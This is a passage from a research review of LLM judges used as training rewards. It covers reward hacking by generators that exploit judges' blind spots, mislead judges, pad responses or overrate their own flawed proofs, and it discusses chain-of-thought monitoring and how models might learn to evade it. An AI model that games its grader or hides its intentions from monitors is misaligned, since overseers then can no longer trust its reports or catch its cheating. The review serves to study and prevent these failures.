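| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Generator's accuracy at step 150 |
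|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Within each family, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. But even the best judge's false positive rate almost tripled, and no pairing raised average held-out accuracy by more than 4 points at any checkpoint. The larger generator gained 5.4 points when known answers were used as the reward, so the judges' rewards seem to explain why it failed to improve under them. The smaller generator made no clear gain even with known answers, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is only weak evidence against that judge. Its collapse under the weakest judges is stronger evidence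 against them.

Accuracy on the solutions sampled during training looked much better, rising from 23% to 47% for the smaller generator with the Qwen2.5-7B judge. Wang checked four of the pairings in which this accuracy rose and found that the generators' random samples had mostly moved closer to the answers to which they already assigned the highest probability. The same happened when the reward was based on known answers. A developer who watched only the training samples could easily mistake this shift for better problem-solving.

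The accepted wrong answers contained ordinary reasoning errors. Of the 220 that Wang examined, 127 started from a wrong plan (for example, one with a missing step), 54 contained an arithmetic error, and 28 resulted from misreading a quantity. The Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

#### The judge's ability or its distance from the generator

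Kenton and colleagues had suggested that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the generator. On that view the distance between the two matters, and a strong judge would offer less protection against a strong generator. Wang measured the distance as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the generator's accuracy. The degree of hacking was

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

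where *f*₀ is the judge's false positive rate before training and *f* its current rate. A value of 0.5 means that the judge now accepts half of the share of wrong answers that it used to reject.

Before running the relevant experiments, Wang chose two comparisons in which the two explanations predict different results. In the first, the 0.5B generator with the 3B Qwen judge had a larger distance (2.40) than the 1.5B generator with the 7B judge (1.49). *h* reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge, although the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long if distance determined the timing. In the second comparison, the pairing with the larger distance also failed sooner, after 19 steps compared with 37 for the other pairing.

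Across all twelve pairings, the depth of hacking correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the distance, and only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. This favours the judge's own ability as the explanation, but Wang could not formally separate the two explanations because the distance is calculated from the AUC. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about as well as its generator did. The results therefore leave open the case that worried Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is clearly weaker than the generator.

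Among the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the one from the same family as the generators, Qwen, held up best. But it was also the most skilled at the start, and no run used a generator from another family, so its skill could have offset some harm from the shared family.

### Predicting failure before training

Wang also tried to predict the depth of hacking from measurements made before training. Wang compared eight candidate measures with three simple baselines, including AUC, on eight pairings whose results were already known. Wang then used a written rule to select the calibration slope, which is how quickly a solution's chance of being right rises with the judge's score.

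Wang then ran a blind test, first recording a cryptographic hash of the file containing the selected measure and its fitted formula so that any later change would be detectable. Results from twelve runs with three new judges were saved to a folder that stayed closed until Wang had rechecked the hashes. The calibration slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly and had about half the average error. But a random guess would order three judges perfectly one time in six, so the test was inconclusive.

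A judge's overall skill also can't show which of its errors the generator will pick up. For that, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the judge's acceptance rate with the generator's habits:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

Here *N* is the number of responses in a training step (256 in their runs), *p* is the share of the untrained generator's responses that contain a given flaw, and *f* is the judge's false positive rate for that flaw. Exposure is the expected number of flawed responses rewarded in each step. For example, a flaw that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of responses and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of only about 1.2, even though the judge misses it more often.

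Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of response that made no real attempt at the problem but that some judges accept as correct. Their generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced only 19 of these in 174,760 responses by itself. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the generator on its own correct answers, with each kind replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then trained the generator with GRPO and seven judges in 36 main runs, including three without planted responses. In 12 of these runs, the generator came to exploit a judge's acceptance of at least one kind.

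| Predictor | First exploited flaw named correctly (12 runs) | AUC for whether a flaw is exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Generator's habit alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The last column gives the probability that an exploited flaw scored higher than an unexploited one, based on the 24 runs with the four main judges. A judge's overall accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting exploitation. For example, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge had a higher false positive rate on the flaws that mattered.

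In six further runs, the researchers planted only two flaws and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first in all six. Predictions based on the false positive rate alone would have been wrong in four runs, and predictions based on the generator's habit alone would have been wrong in the other two.

Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens later. In three of those six runs, the second flaw had replaced the first by the end of training. Once most responses in a group contain the same accepted flaw, each one earns little advantage, and another flaw can spread if the judge accepts it more often. A version of the formula that allows for this comparison within the group is

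$$p\,\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where *q* is the share of all responses that the judge accepts before training. A flaw that passes 60% of the time gains ground when the judge accepts 20% of all responses, but loses ground when it accepts 65%. This version raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because it correctly predicted less exploitation on easy problems. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the judges accepted about a fifth of responses at first, compared with almost two thirds on easy ones.

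The formula quantifies a shared blind spot. However, most of these judges had the known answer to compare with, and the flaws were planted non-answers. Applying the method to reasoning would require sorting a generator's wrong steps by type and measuring how often the critic accepts each type. Rare types would need many samples, and Lyu and colleagues could test only flaws they already knew about.

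### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges gave a verdict without writing any reasoning. Judges that reason first usually do better in fixed tests, but they may not provide a better training reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared the two kinds at Meta and Yale. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who wrote the survey of reward models.)

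The experiment had four stages:

1. The open-weight OpenAI model gpt-oss-120b scored responses to general requests from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 labelled examples.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict the scores. Some judges gave only a score. Others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then received further training with GRPO, in which a prediction that was off by *d* points earned a reward of 1 − *d*²/81.
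3. The judges' scores became the only reward for three generators, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which trained for up to 1,200 steps.
4. At intervals during training, gpt-oss-120b scored the generators' responses to 1,000 new requests.

The judges scored whole responses, and most of the requests had no answer key. The results are therefore about judges in general and do not directly test the scoring of reasoning steps.

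In the next table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of how well two raters match, multiplied by 100. The last column shows how the scores from gpt-oss-120b changed as the generators trained.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Outcome of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
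| 4B, reasons first | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| 8B, reasons first | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |
| 4B, reasons first, but did not learn from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasons first, but did not learn from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

A judge's agreement on fixed responses did not predict how well generators trained on its scores would do. The 14B judge that used rubrics had the highest agreement, but its generators ended up with high scores from that judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b. The 4B judge that reasoned had lower agreement than either 14B judge, but its generators kept improving when scored by gpt-oss-120b.

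Among the judges that only gave a score, larger ones delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, which agrees with Wang's results. No judge size prevented the decline, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the original generator. More reasoning also helped. The researchers trained three 8B judges on reasoning of different lengths from gpt-oss-120b, and the judges wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens on average. The judge that reasoned least led to the most severe hacking, and the one that reasoned most led to the highest scores.

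When generators were trained with the judges that reasoned at length, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. The researchers read the responses and found that the successful generators had got high scores by misleading the judges, including gpt-oss-120b.

The final evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, had also supplied the judges' labels, so its approval was not an independent check. This may explain why the reasoning judges looked so much better. A judge that only predicts scores makes many mistakes that gpt-oss-120b does not, so gpt-oss-120b gives low scores to a generator that exploits them. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably shares more of its mistakes. A generator that exploits those shared mistakes will get high scores from both, and the evaluator will not detect the hacking. The judges that reasoned without having learned from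 gpt-oss-120b's reasoning support this explanation, since the evaluator did detect their generators' hacking. However, those judges also agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less often, so the experiment does not prove it.

Changing the evaluator did not expose the problem. The Llama generator trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The evaluator, GPT-4.1, had not labelled any of the training data and compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one by one. But it comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, so it was not an unrelated judge.

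### Following the gap with a second judge

A second judge is more informative if it had no part in training the first, and if the developer uses it throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a rubric for each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model from another family, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the Qwen3 models' responses to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge did not supply the reward because it cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

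On medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter generator rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score dropped 22 points from its peak.

The researchers treat the moment when the two curves part as the sign of reward hacking and ignore the size of the gap. One judge may simply be more lenient, and a constant difference in leniency leaves the shapes of the curves alone. Even the assumption of a constant difference is stronger than necessary. If a judge accepts a share *t* of right solutions and *f* of wrong ones, and the generator is right with probability *a*, the judge's pass rate is

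$$v = f + (t-f)\,a$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct responses (*t* = 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.3). If the generator's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the pass rate rises from 60% to 84%. The pass rate is then 6 points below accuracy instead of 10 points above it, although the judge's error rates have not changed. But as long as those rates stay fixed and *t* is greater than *f*, the pass rate and accuracy must move in the same direction. If one rises while the other falls, the generator must have moved towards responses on which the judge has different error rates.

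This reasoning treats the stronger judge's verdicts as correct, but that judge's error rates can change too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for other evidence. Late in training, the generator's responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied general criteria but added little content. Also, at step 600, GPT-4o mini often marked a criterion as met when the stronger judge marked it as unmet, but rarely did the reverse.

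Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the same responses can mislead both. This happened in the experiment with gpt-oss-120b and in Zhou's self-training runs.

#### Changing which criteria earn a reward

The method the paper is named after removes a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. All responses to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A habit that satisfies one general criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

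The next table shows the results for the 8B generator, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| | Score on training questions | Stronger judge, medical test | Stronger judge, science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 98.0 medical, 94.8 science | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria removed | 97.8 medical, 96.3 science | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria removed | 97.6 medical, 95.7 science | 30.1 | 57.4 |

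These runs differ little in their training scores but more in the stronger judge's scores, especially in science. Removing criteria did not raise the peak much, and performance still declined afterwards. With half the criteria removed, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Removing similar criteria together worked better, presumably because a near-duplicate can otherwise keep rewarding the same habit. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did slightly worse than the full rubric.

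### A critic measured against program rules

Program rules can be used to evaluate a critic without relying on a second judge. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used them to evaluate critics of computer-use agents, which are models that carry out tasks by clicking and typing in ordinary software. The critic reads the record of an attempt, and a program separately checks whether the agent completed the task. The critic judges actions and screenshots rather than written reasoning, but it similarly has to find the decisive error in a long sequence.

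Existing critics often look at many screenshots at once. Wan and colleagues found that accuracy falls as more screenshots are added, even when the decisive one is always among them. SeekJudge, a 9-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3.5, first describes each step in text. It then chooses individual screenshots to examine, up to eight times, before scoring the attempt and each step. The reward is

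$$R = S_{\text{attempt}} + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} S_k$$

where *S*ₖ is the score for step *k* and *n* is the number of steps. Averaging the step scores leaves room for the padding seen in one of the process-reward runs.

The researchers trained two agents separately on tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and an operating system. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed according to the program rules, averaged over the three settings. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are earlier model-based critics.

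| Training reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Program rules | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |

SeekJudge beat the program rules by 3.3 points on average, about 2.9 times the standard error. The researchers averaged evaluations from every 15 steps of training, so the advantage does not come from picking the best checkpoint. Training on the rules gave the highest success on the training tasks, which suggests that those agents learned solutions that generalized less well. But each setting had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks.

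The rules also make mistakes. They disagreed with another model-based judge on 71 attempts, and people who rechecked those attempts without knowing which verdict came from which sided with the judge more often. But SeekJudge's reward did not use the rules, so they provided an independent check. If the critic had only taught the agents to look successful, this score would not have risen.

SeekJudge was the best critic for training, though it was not the strictest. On a human-labelled set of 278 difficult attempts, it accepted 81% of the successful ones, and 69% of the attempts it accepted were successful. For CUAJudge running on Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 62% and 72%. SeekJudge therefore accepted about 50% more failed attempts than CUAJudge. Its graded scores may have compensated for this if they still ranked most failed attempts below successful ones.

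### Critics that advise and critics that grade

Developers can also train the critic, for example by having it write advice, letting the generator revise its answer, and rewarding the critic if the revision is right. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this teaches a critic to give more helpful advice but leaves it poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

They trained a Qwen2.5-3B critic on GSM8K while keeping the generator fixed. If *r* is 1 for a right original answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r*′ records the same for the revision, the three rewards they tried were:

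| Reward for the critic | What the critic learned |
|---|---|
| *r*′ | To leave answers alone, including many wrong ones |
| *r*′ − *r* | Much the same |
| 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, otherwise 0 | To suggest more changes, including to right answers |

The similarity between the first two rewards is unsurprising because the critic cannot affect the original answer. Subtracting *r* therefore does not change which advice earns more. The third reward gives only a small penalty for turning a right answer wrong. A critic that does this four times for every wrong answer it corrects loses 0.8 and gains 1, so its net reward is still positive.

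In all three cases, the critic became better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other. If a developer used its verdicts as a reward, the critic would accept too many wrong answers or reject too many right ones, even though its feedback had improved the generator's revisions.

Xi and colleagues solved this by training in two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward only when its verdict on the original answer was correct. In the second, it still earned that reward, but it also earned one for successful revisions and was penalized for drifting from the first-stage critic. With Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others. Both stages need known answers, so on problems without an answer key the critic has to rely on what it learned elsewhere.

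## What developers report about critics in full pipelines

Developers of full systems change many parts of a training run at once, so their reports are harder to interpret than those of researchers who study critics, who usually change one part at a time. But the developers also work with much stronger models. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system in detail. The system writes mathematical proofs in prose and gets its training reward from a critic.

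### Training the critic on expert scores

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics website, giving priority to olympiads and to problems since 2010 that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. These tended to be short and contain errors, so the researchers had the model revise them over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

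The critic, also a DeepSeek model, reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution. It summarises any faults it finds and gives a score on the same scale. If the experts gave the proof a score of *s* and the critic gives it *s*′, the critic's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)$$

where *R*_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward penalises the critic equally for scoring a proof too high and too low. In the runs by Rad and colleagues, however, a checker that accepted wrong programs did more harm than one that rejected correct ones. The reward also favours hedging. Suppose the critic assigns a 40% chance that a proof deserves 1, a 20% chance that it deserves 0.5 and a 40% chance that it deserves 0. Its expected reward is 0.6 if it answers 0.5, but only 0.5 if it answers 1 or 0. A score of 0.5 can therefore reflect either a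 minor fault in the proof or the critic's uncertainty.

### False objections and a second critic

The reward depended on the critic's score but not its reasons, just as an outcome reward doesn't depend on the steps behind an answer. If a proof failed because it divided by a quantity that could be zero, the critic could object instead to a valid induction step, score the proof 0 and still receive the full reward.

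To correct this, experts scored a set of the critic's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a second critic, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the first critic's analysis, then checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score, *R*_meta, became another factor in the first critic's reward:

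$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

A correct score based on an invented fault now received no reward if the second critic gave the analysis a 0. The researchers also trained the improved first critic on the expert-scored analyses so one model could do both jobs.

On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the second critic measured this quality, and its scores had also been part of the reward. The analyses may have become more accurate or just better at scoring well with the second critic. Expert scores for the new analyses would distinguish the two, but the paper gives none.

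The improvement also affects false objections more than missed errors. The second critic mainly checks faults the first has reported, so it has little to check when the first misses an error and reports nothing. The first critic's proof scores stayed equally accurate, which suggests that it gave better reasons without getting better at telling sound proofs from unsound ones. The paper does not report the first critic's false positive rate.

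### The generator's reward

DeepSeek initialized the generator with the critic's weights and trained it with GRPO. In the simplest version, the reward was the critic's score for the proof. Shao and colleagues noticed that when the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They do not report how often this happened.

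The generator could improve its proofs when it received outside objections. It had also started from the critic's weights, so it probably did not lack the critic's knowledge. One possible explanation is the effect Tsui measured, in which models leave errors in their own text that they would correct in a user's. Another is that the reward covered only the proof, so the generator had no incentive to assess it honestly. The paper does not test either explanation.

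The researchers responded by making self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof followed by an analysis of it, which includes its own score *s*′. The critic scores the proof (*s*) and, in its second role, the quality of the generator's analysis (*q*). The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\Big[0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,q\Big]$$

The table shows the rewards for several combinations, assuming that the format is valid and the analysis gets full marks for quality.

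| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that fails gets a reward of 0.24 if it reports the failure and 0 if it claims success. A proof that the critic fully accepts gets at least 0.76, so reporting a failure never gets a higher reward than succeeding. On a very hard problem, the critic might give every proof in a group a 0, and GRPO could then reinforce only differences in the quality of the self-assessments.

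But the reward measures honesty by agreement with the critic. If the critic fully accepts a proof with a fatal error, the generator receives 1.00 for calling the proof correct and 0.76 for reporting the error and scoring the proof 0. Training therefore discourages the generator from reporting errors that the critic misses. The two models could end up sharing a blind spot, even if the generator could originally detect the error.

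### Labels without people

As the generator improved, its errors became more subtle, and experts needed more time to find them. At first, DeepSeek helped the experts by showing them faults that the critic had reported over several readings. It then automated the labelling:

1. The critic writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model in its second role makes *m* assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
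3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis contains a valid objection, the label is 1. Any other proof is either discarded or sent to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human labels entirely.

Checking a critic's objections makes repeated reading much more useful. In the earlier example of a critic with a 5% false alarm rate, only 44% of correct solutions passed sixteen readings. If a second check dismissed nine out of ten false alarms, 92% would pass.

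It cannot catch errors that the critic never reports. The next table uses invented settings of sixteen analyses and *k* = 2, on the assumption that the readings are independent and the second check is always right. Each row describes a flawed proof.

| Chance that one reading finds the error | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to an expert | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 11% | 3% |
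| 5% | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An error that the critic finds in one reading out of five almost always gets the right label if the proof stays in the data. The next critic can then learn to find it in a single reading, so extra computing time produces better training data.

The effect reverses for errors that the critic rarely finds. If it finds an error in 5% of readings, about 70% of the proofs with that error will be automatically labeled "correct", and a critic trained on those labels will do best by accepting the error. With these settings, errors that the critic finds in more than about 7% of readings become easier to catch, while errors it finds less often may become blind spots. If the generator has already learned to make one of these rarely found errors often, many of the new training proofs will contain it.

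Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no figures. Even if overall agreement is high, the automatic procedure could still label a rare type of error as correct nearly every time.

### Results graded by the pipeline's own critic

The generator and critic became more closely related as training went on. In each round, DeepSeek trained the critic and then started the generator from the critic's weights. From the second round on, the critic started from a checkpoint that combined the previous round's proving and checking skills. DeepSeek created this checkpoint by rejection fine-tuning: sampling responses from a model, keeping those that pass a filter and training on them.

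Sharing weights may have helped the generator. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to check their own solutions solved mathematics problems about as well as models trained to solve them, sometimes better, and with less text. But a generator that shares the critic's weights may also pick up its mistakes. DeepSeek did not report a run with an unrelated critic, so its results don't show which effect was larger.

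The critic also graded some of the results that the paper reports as evidence of progress.

| Result | Grader |
|---|---|
| Better analyses of held-out proofs | The second critic |
| Higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems | The final critic, by majority vote of 8 readings |
| Better proofs after revision on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO Shortlist | The final critic, by majority vote of 32 readings |
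| IMO 2025, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and Putnam 2024 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the weakest of these because DeepSeek had trained its generator to satisfy earlier versions of this critic, while the other two models had no such training. The difference could reflect better proofs, proofs that fit the critic's preferences, or both.

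On the Shortlist problems, the generator revised its work until it gave itself a perfect score or ran out of attempts. The critic's scores rose as the limit on attempts increased to eight. When the generator chose the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, the critic also scored the chosen proofs well above average. Shao and colleagues conclude that the generator can reliably distinguish good proofs from flawed ones, but the result shows only that it agrees with the critic, whose scores it had learned to predict.

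### What the experts' grades show

For the three competitions, the final generator wrote, checked and revised the proofs itself. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and analysed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported faults. The generator wrote one revised proof from each pair, so a round could add 512 proofs. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

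Experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

| Competition | Fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, well above the best human score of 90. On the 30 easier IMO-ProofBench problems, it did better than a Google DeepMind system that had won IMO gold, and it was competitive with that system on the 30 harder ones. DeepSeek's own experts graded its system's proofs, while the other scores came from the benchmark's creators.

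The competition grades are the strongest evidence in the paper because the experts' verdicts on these proofs were not part of the reward. The experts accepted 20 proofs as complete across 24 problems. If training had mainly taught the generator to exploit the critic, they would have found hidden errors in the proofs with the highest scores. The whole system can evidently produce and select correct proofs of very hard statements, even though its training was circular.

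It is less clear how much the critic's rewards contributed. The experts did not grade proofs that the generator produced before this training using the same search, so their results do not separate the effect of training from the effect of writing and checking thousands of proofs. All three competitions also took place before DeepSeek released the model in November 2025, and their solutions were already public.

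The results also give some evidence about the critic's false positive rate, though not enough to estimate it. Every proof that fully solved its problem had passed all 64 readings. On the four remaining problems, the generator typically identified the real faults in its proofs. Since the search stops as soon as one proof passes every reading, the model probably rejected every candidate on most of these problems, possibly thousands of flawed proofs. That would be unlikely if the generator could easily produce errors that all 64 readings miss.

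However, proofs of the same statement often share an approach and its errors, so thousands of rejected proofs for a few problems are far less informative than thousands of independent examples would be. Passing 64 readings is also a much stricter test than receiving one high score, and the reward formula uses only one score. To estimate the false positive rate during training, experts would need to grade a random sample of the proofs the generator wrote at that stage, including those the critic gave full marks.

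### Why DeepSeek-R1 did not use process reward models

Ten months earlier, DeepSeek had decided against process reward models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, its January 2025 paper on a general reasoning model, it listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
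- A learned critic leads to reward hacking. Retraining it takes additional computing power and complicates the pipeline.

DeepSeek accepted that critics that score reasoning can help rank finished solutions. It also cautioned that its own failures with critics did not mean the approach could never work. R1 learned its reasoning mainly from problems with checkable answers, so it did not need a critic.

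*DeepSeekMath-V2* avoids the first problem by scoring whole proofs, handles the second by combining expert scores with automatic labels, and responds to the third by retraining the critic every round despite the extra work. The later project does not contradict the earlier decision, because DeepSeek adopted a learned critic where it had no answer to check, and the critic did not score each step.

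Retraining may also limit reward hacking, because the critic is trained on the generator's new errors before they become common. But this works only if the labels identify those errors, and the critic itself produced the automatic labels. The most direct test would be to compare how the critic's scores and expert scores changed during training, which Shao and colleagues do not show.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) adapts DeepSeek's search into a procedure in which a model writes several solutions, checks each one several times and averages the scores. The model then revises the best solutions using the feedback from their lowest-scoring checks. It stops when a solution gets a perfect score or after a fixed number of rounds. The search runs while the model is answering a question, so a mistaken check can spoil that answer but doesn't change the model's weights. The same mistake in a training reward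 could affect answers to many later problems.

### Graders that do not see the chain of thought

DeepSeek's critic reads a proof that the generator has written for a reader. Before its final response, a reasoning model produces a chain of thought, a long working text in which it explores ideas and corrects itself. Developers disagree more about whether any grader should see this private reasoning than about grading the proof.

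OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines on the safety evidence a developer should have before continuing to train a frontier model with reinforcement learning. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of their reasoning. OpenAI describes the guidelines as best practices that reflect what it has learned so far and expects to change them. They are not an outside audit of its training runs.

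OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that intends to cheat is easier to catch if it states that intention in its chain of thought. If a grader penalised the statement, the model could avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and training would reinforce either change. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had already presented chains of thought as a promising way to watch for reward hacking, because people could not keep inspecting increasingly complex behaviour by hand.

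*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for monitors in general. The paper appeared on Anthropic's alignment blog, and one of its authors works at the company. A monitor that works well at first may miss later misbehaviour once its verdict is part of the reward, much as a critic does when a generator exploits its blind spot. With a monitor, the developer also loses a source of evidence about what the model is doing.

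Their alternative still uses the monitor, but without penalising the behaviour it detects. It confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. In their experiments, removing these parameters could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed. They tested this only with small models and simple monitors.

#### A written solution and private reasoning

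A critic can judge a proof without knowing how the generator found it. Suppose a model tries three approaches, makes mistakes in two, and writes up the third. The proof is valid if every step in the final version follows. A grader that scored the chain of thought step by step might penalise the two abandoned attempts, even if the model needed them to find the third.

A critic that sees only the written solution can't check reasoning that the solution leaves out. A model may guess an answer and write a plausible derivation for it, or claim to have made a check that it never made. DeepSeek reduced this risk by requiring a rigorous proof even for problems that asked only for an answer, and by having the critic deduct marks for missing details. A reader can then check the solution from its text alone, at least in mathematics. In many other subjects, it is harder to write down everything a reader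 would need to check the conclusion.

Some of the earlier training runs, such as those by Fan and colleagues, rewarded the reasoning itself. Under OpenAI's guideline, a grader could still score an explanation written for the user, but not the chain of thought that came before it.

Training still changes the chain of thought when graders cannot see it. GRPO applies the advantage it computes for a response to the private reasoning too, so any way of thinking that tends to precede high-scoring answers becomes more likely. If the critic accepts a certain kind of faulty proof, the generator can still learn the reasoning that leads to it. Hiding the chain of thought removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good to a grader.

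Other trends may also make chains of thought less informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how far the models can control what they write in their chains of thought. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

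#### Accidental exposure and possible remedies

A developer that tries to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought can still expose it by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Claude Mythos was being trained. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training.

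Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier error. The percentage measures how often the reward function had access to the private reasoning. It does not measure how strongly that text influenced the scores, so it cannot show how much the models' reasoning changed as a result.

It may be possible to make private reasoning more informative without having a critic judge it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a chain of thought *C* for how much it reveals about the model's output *Y*. The measure is their mutual information,

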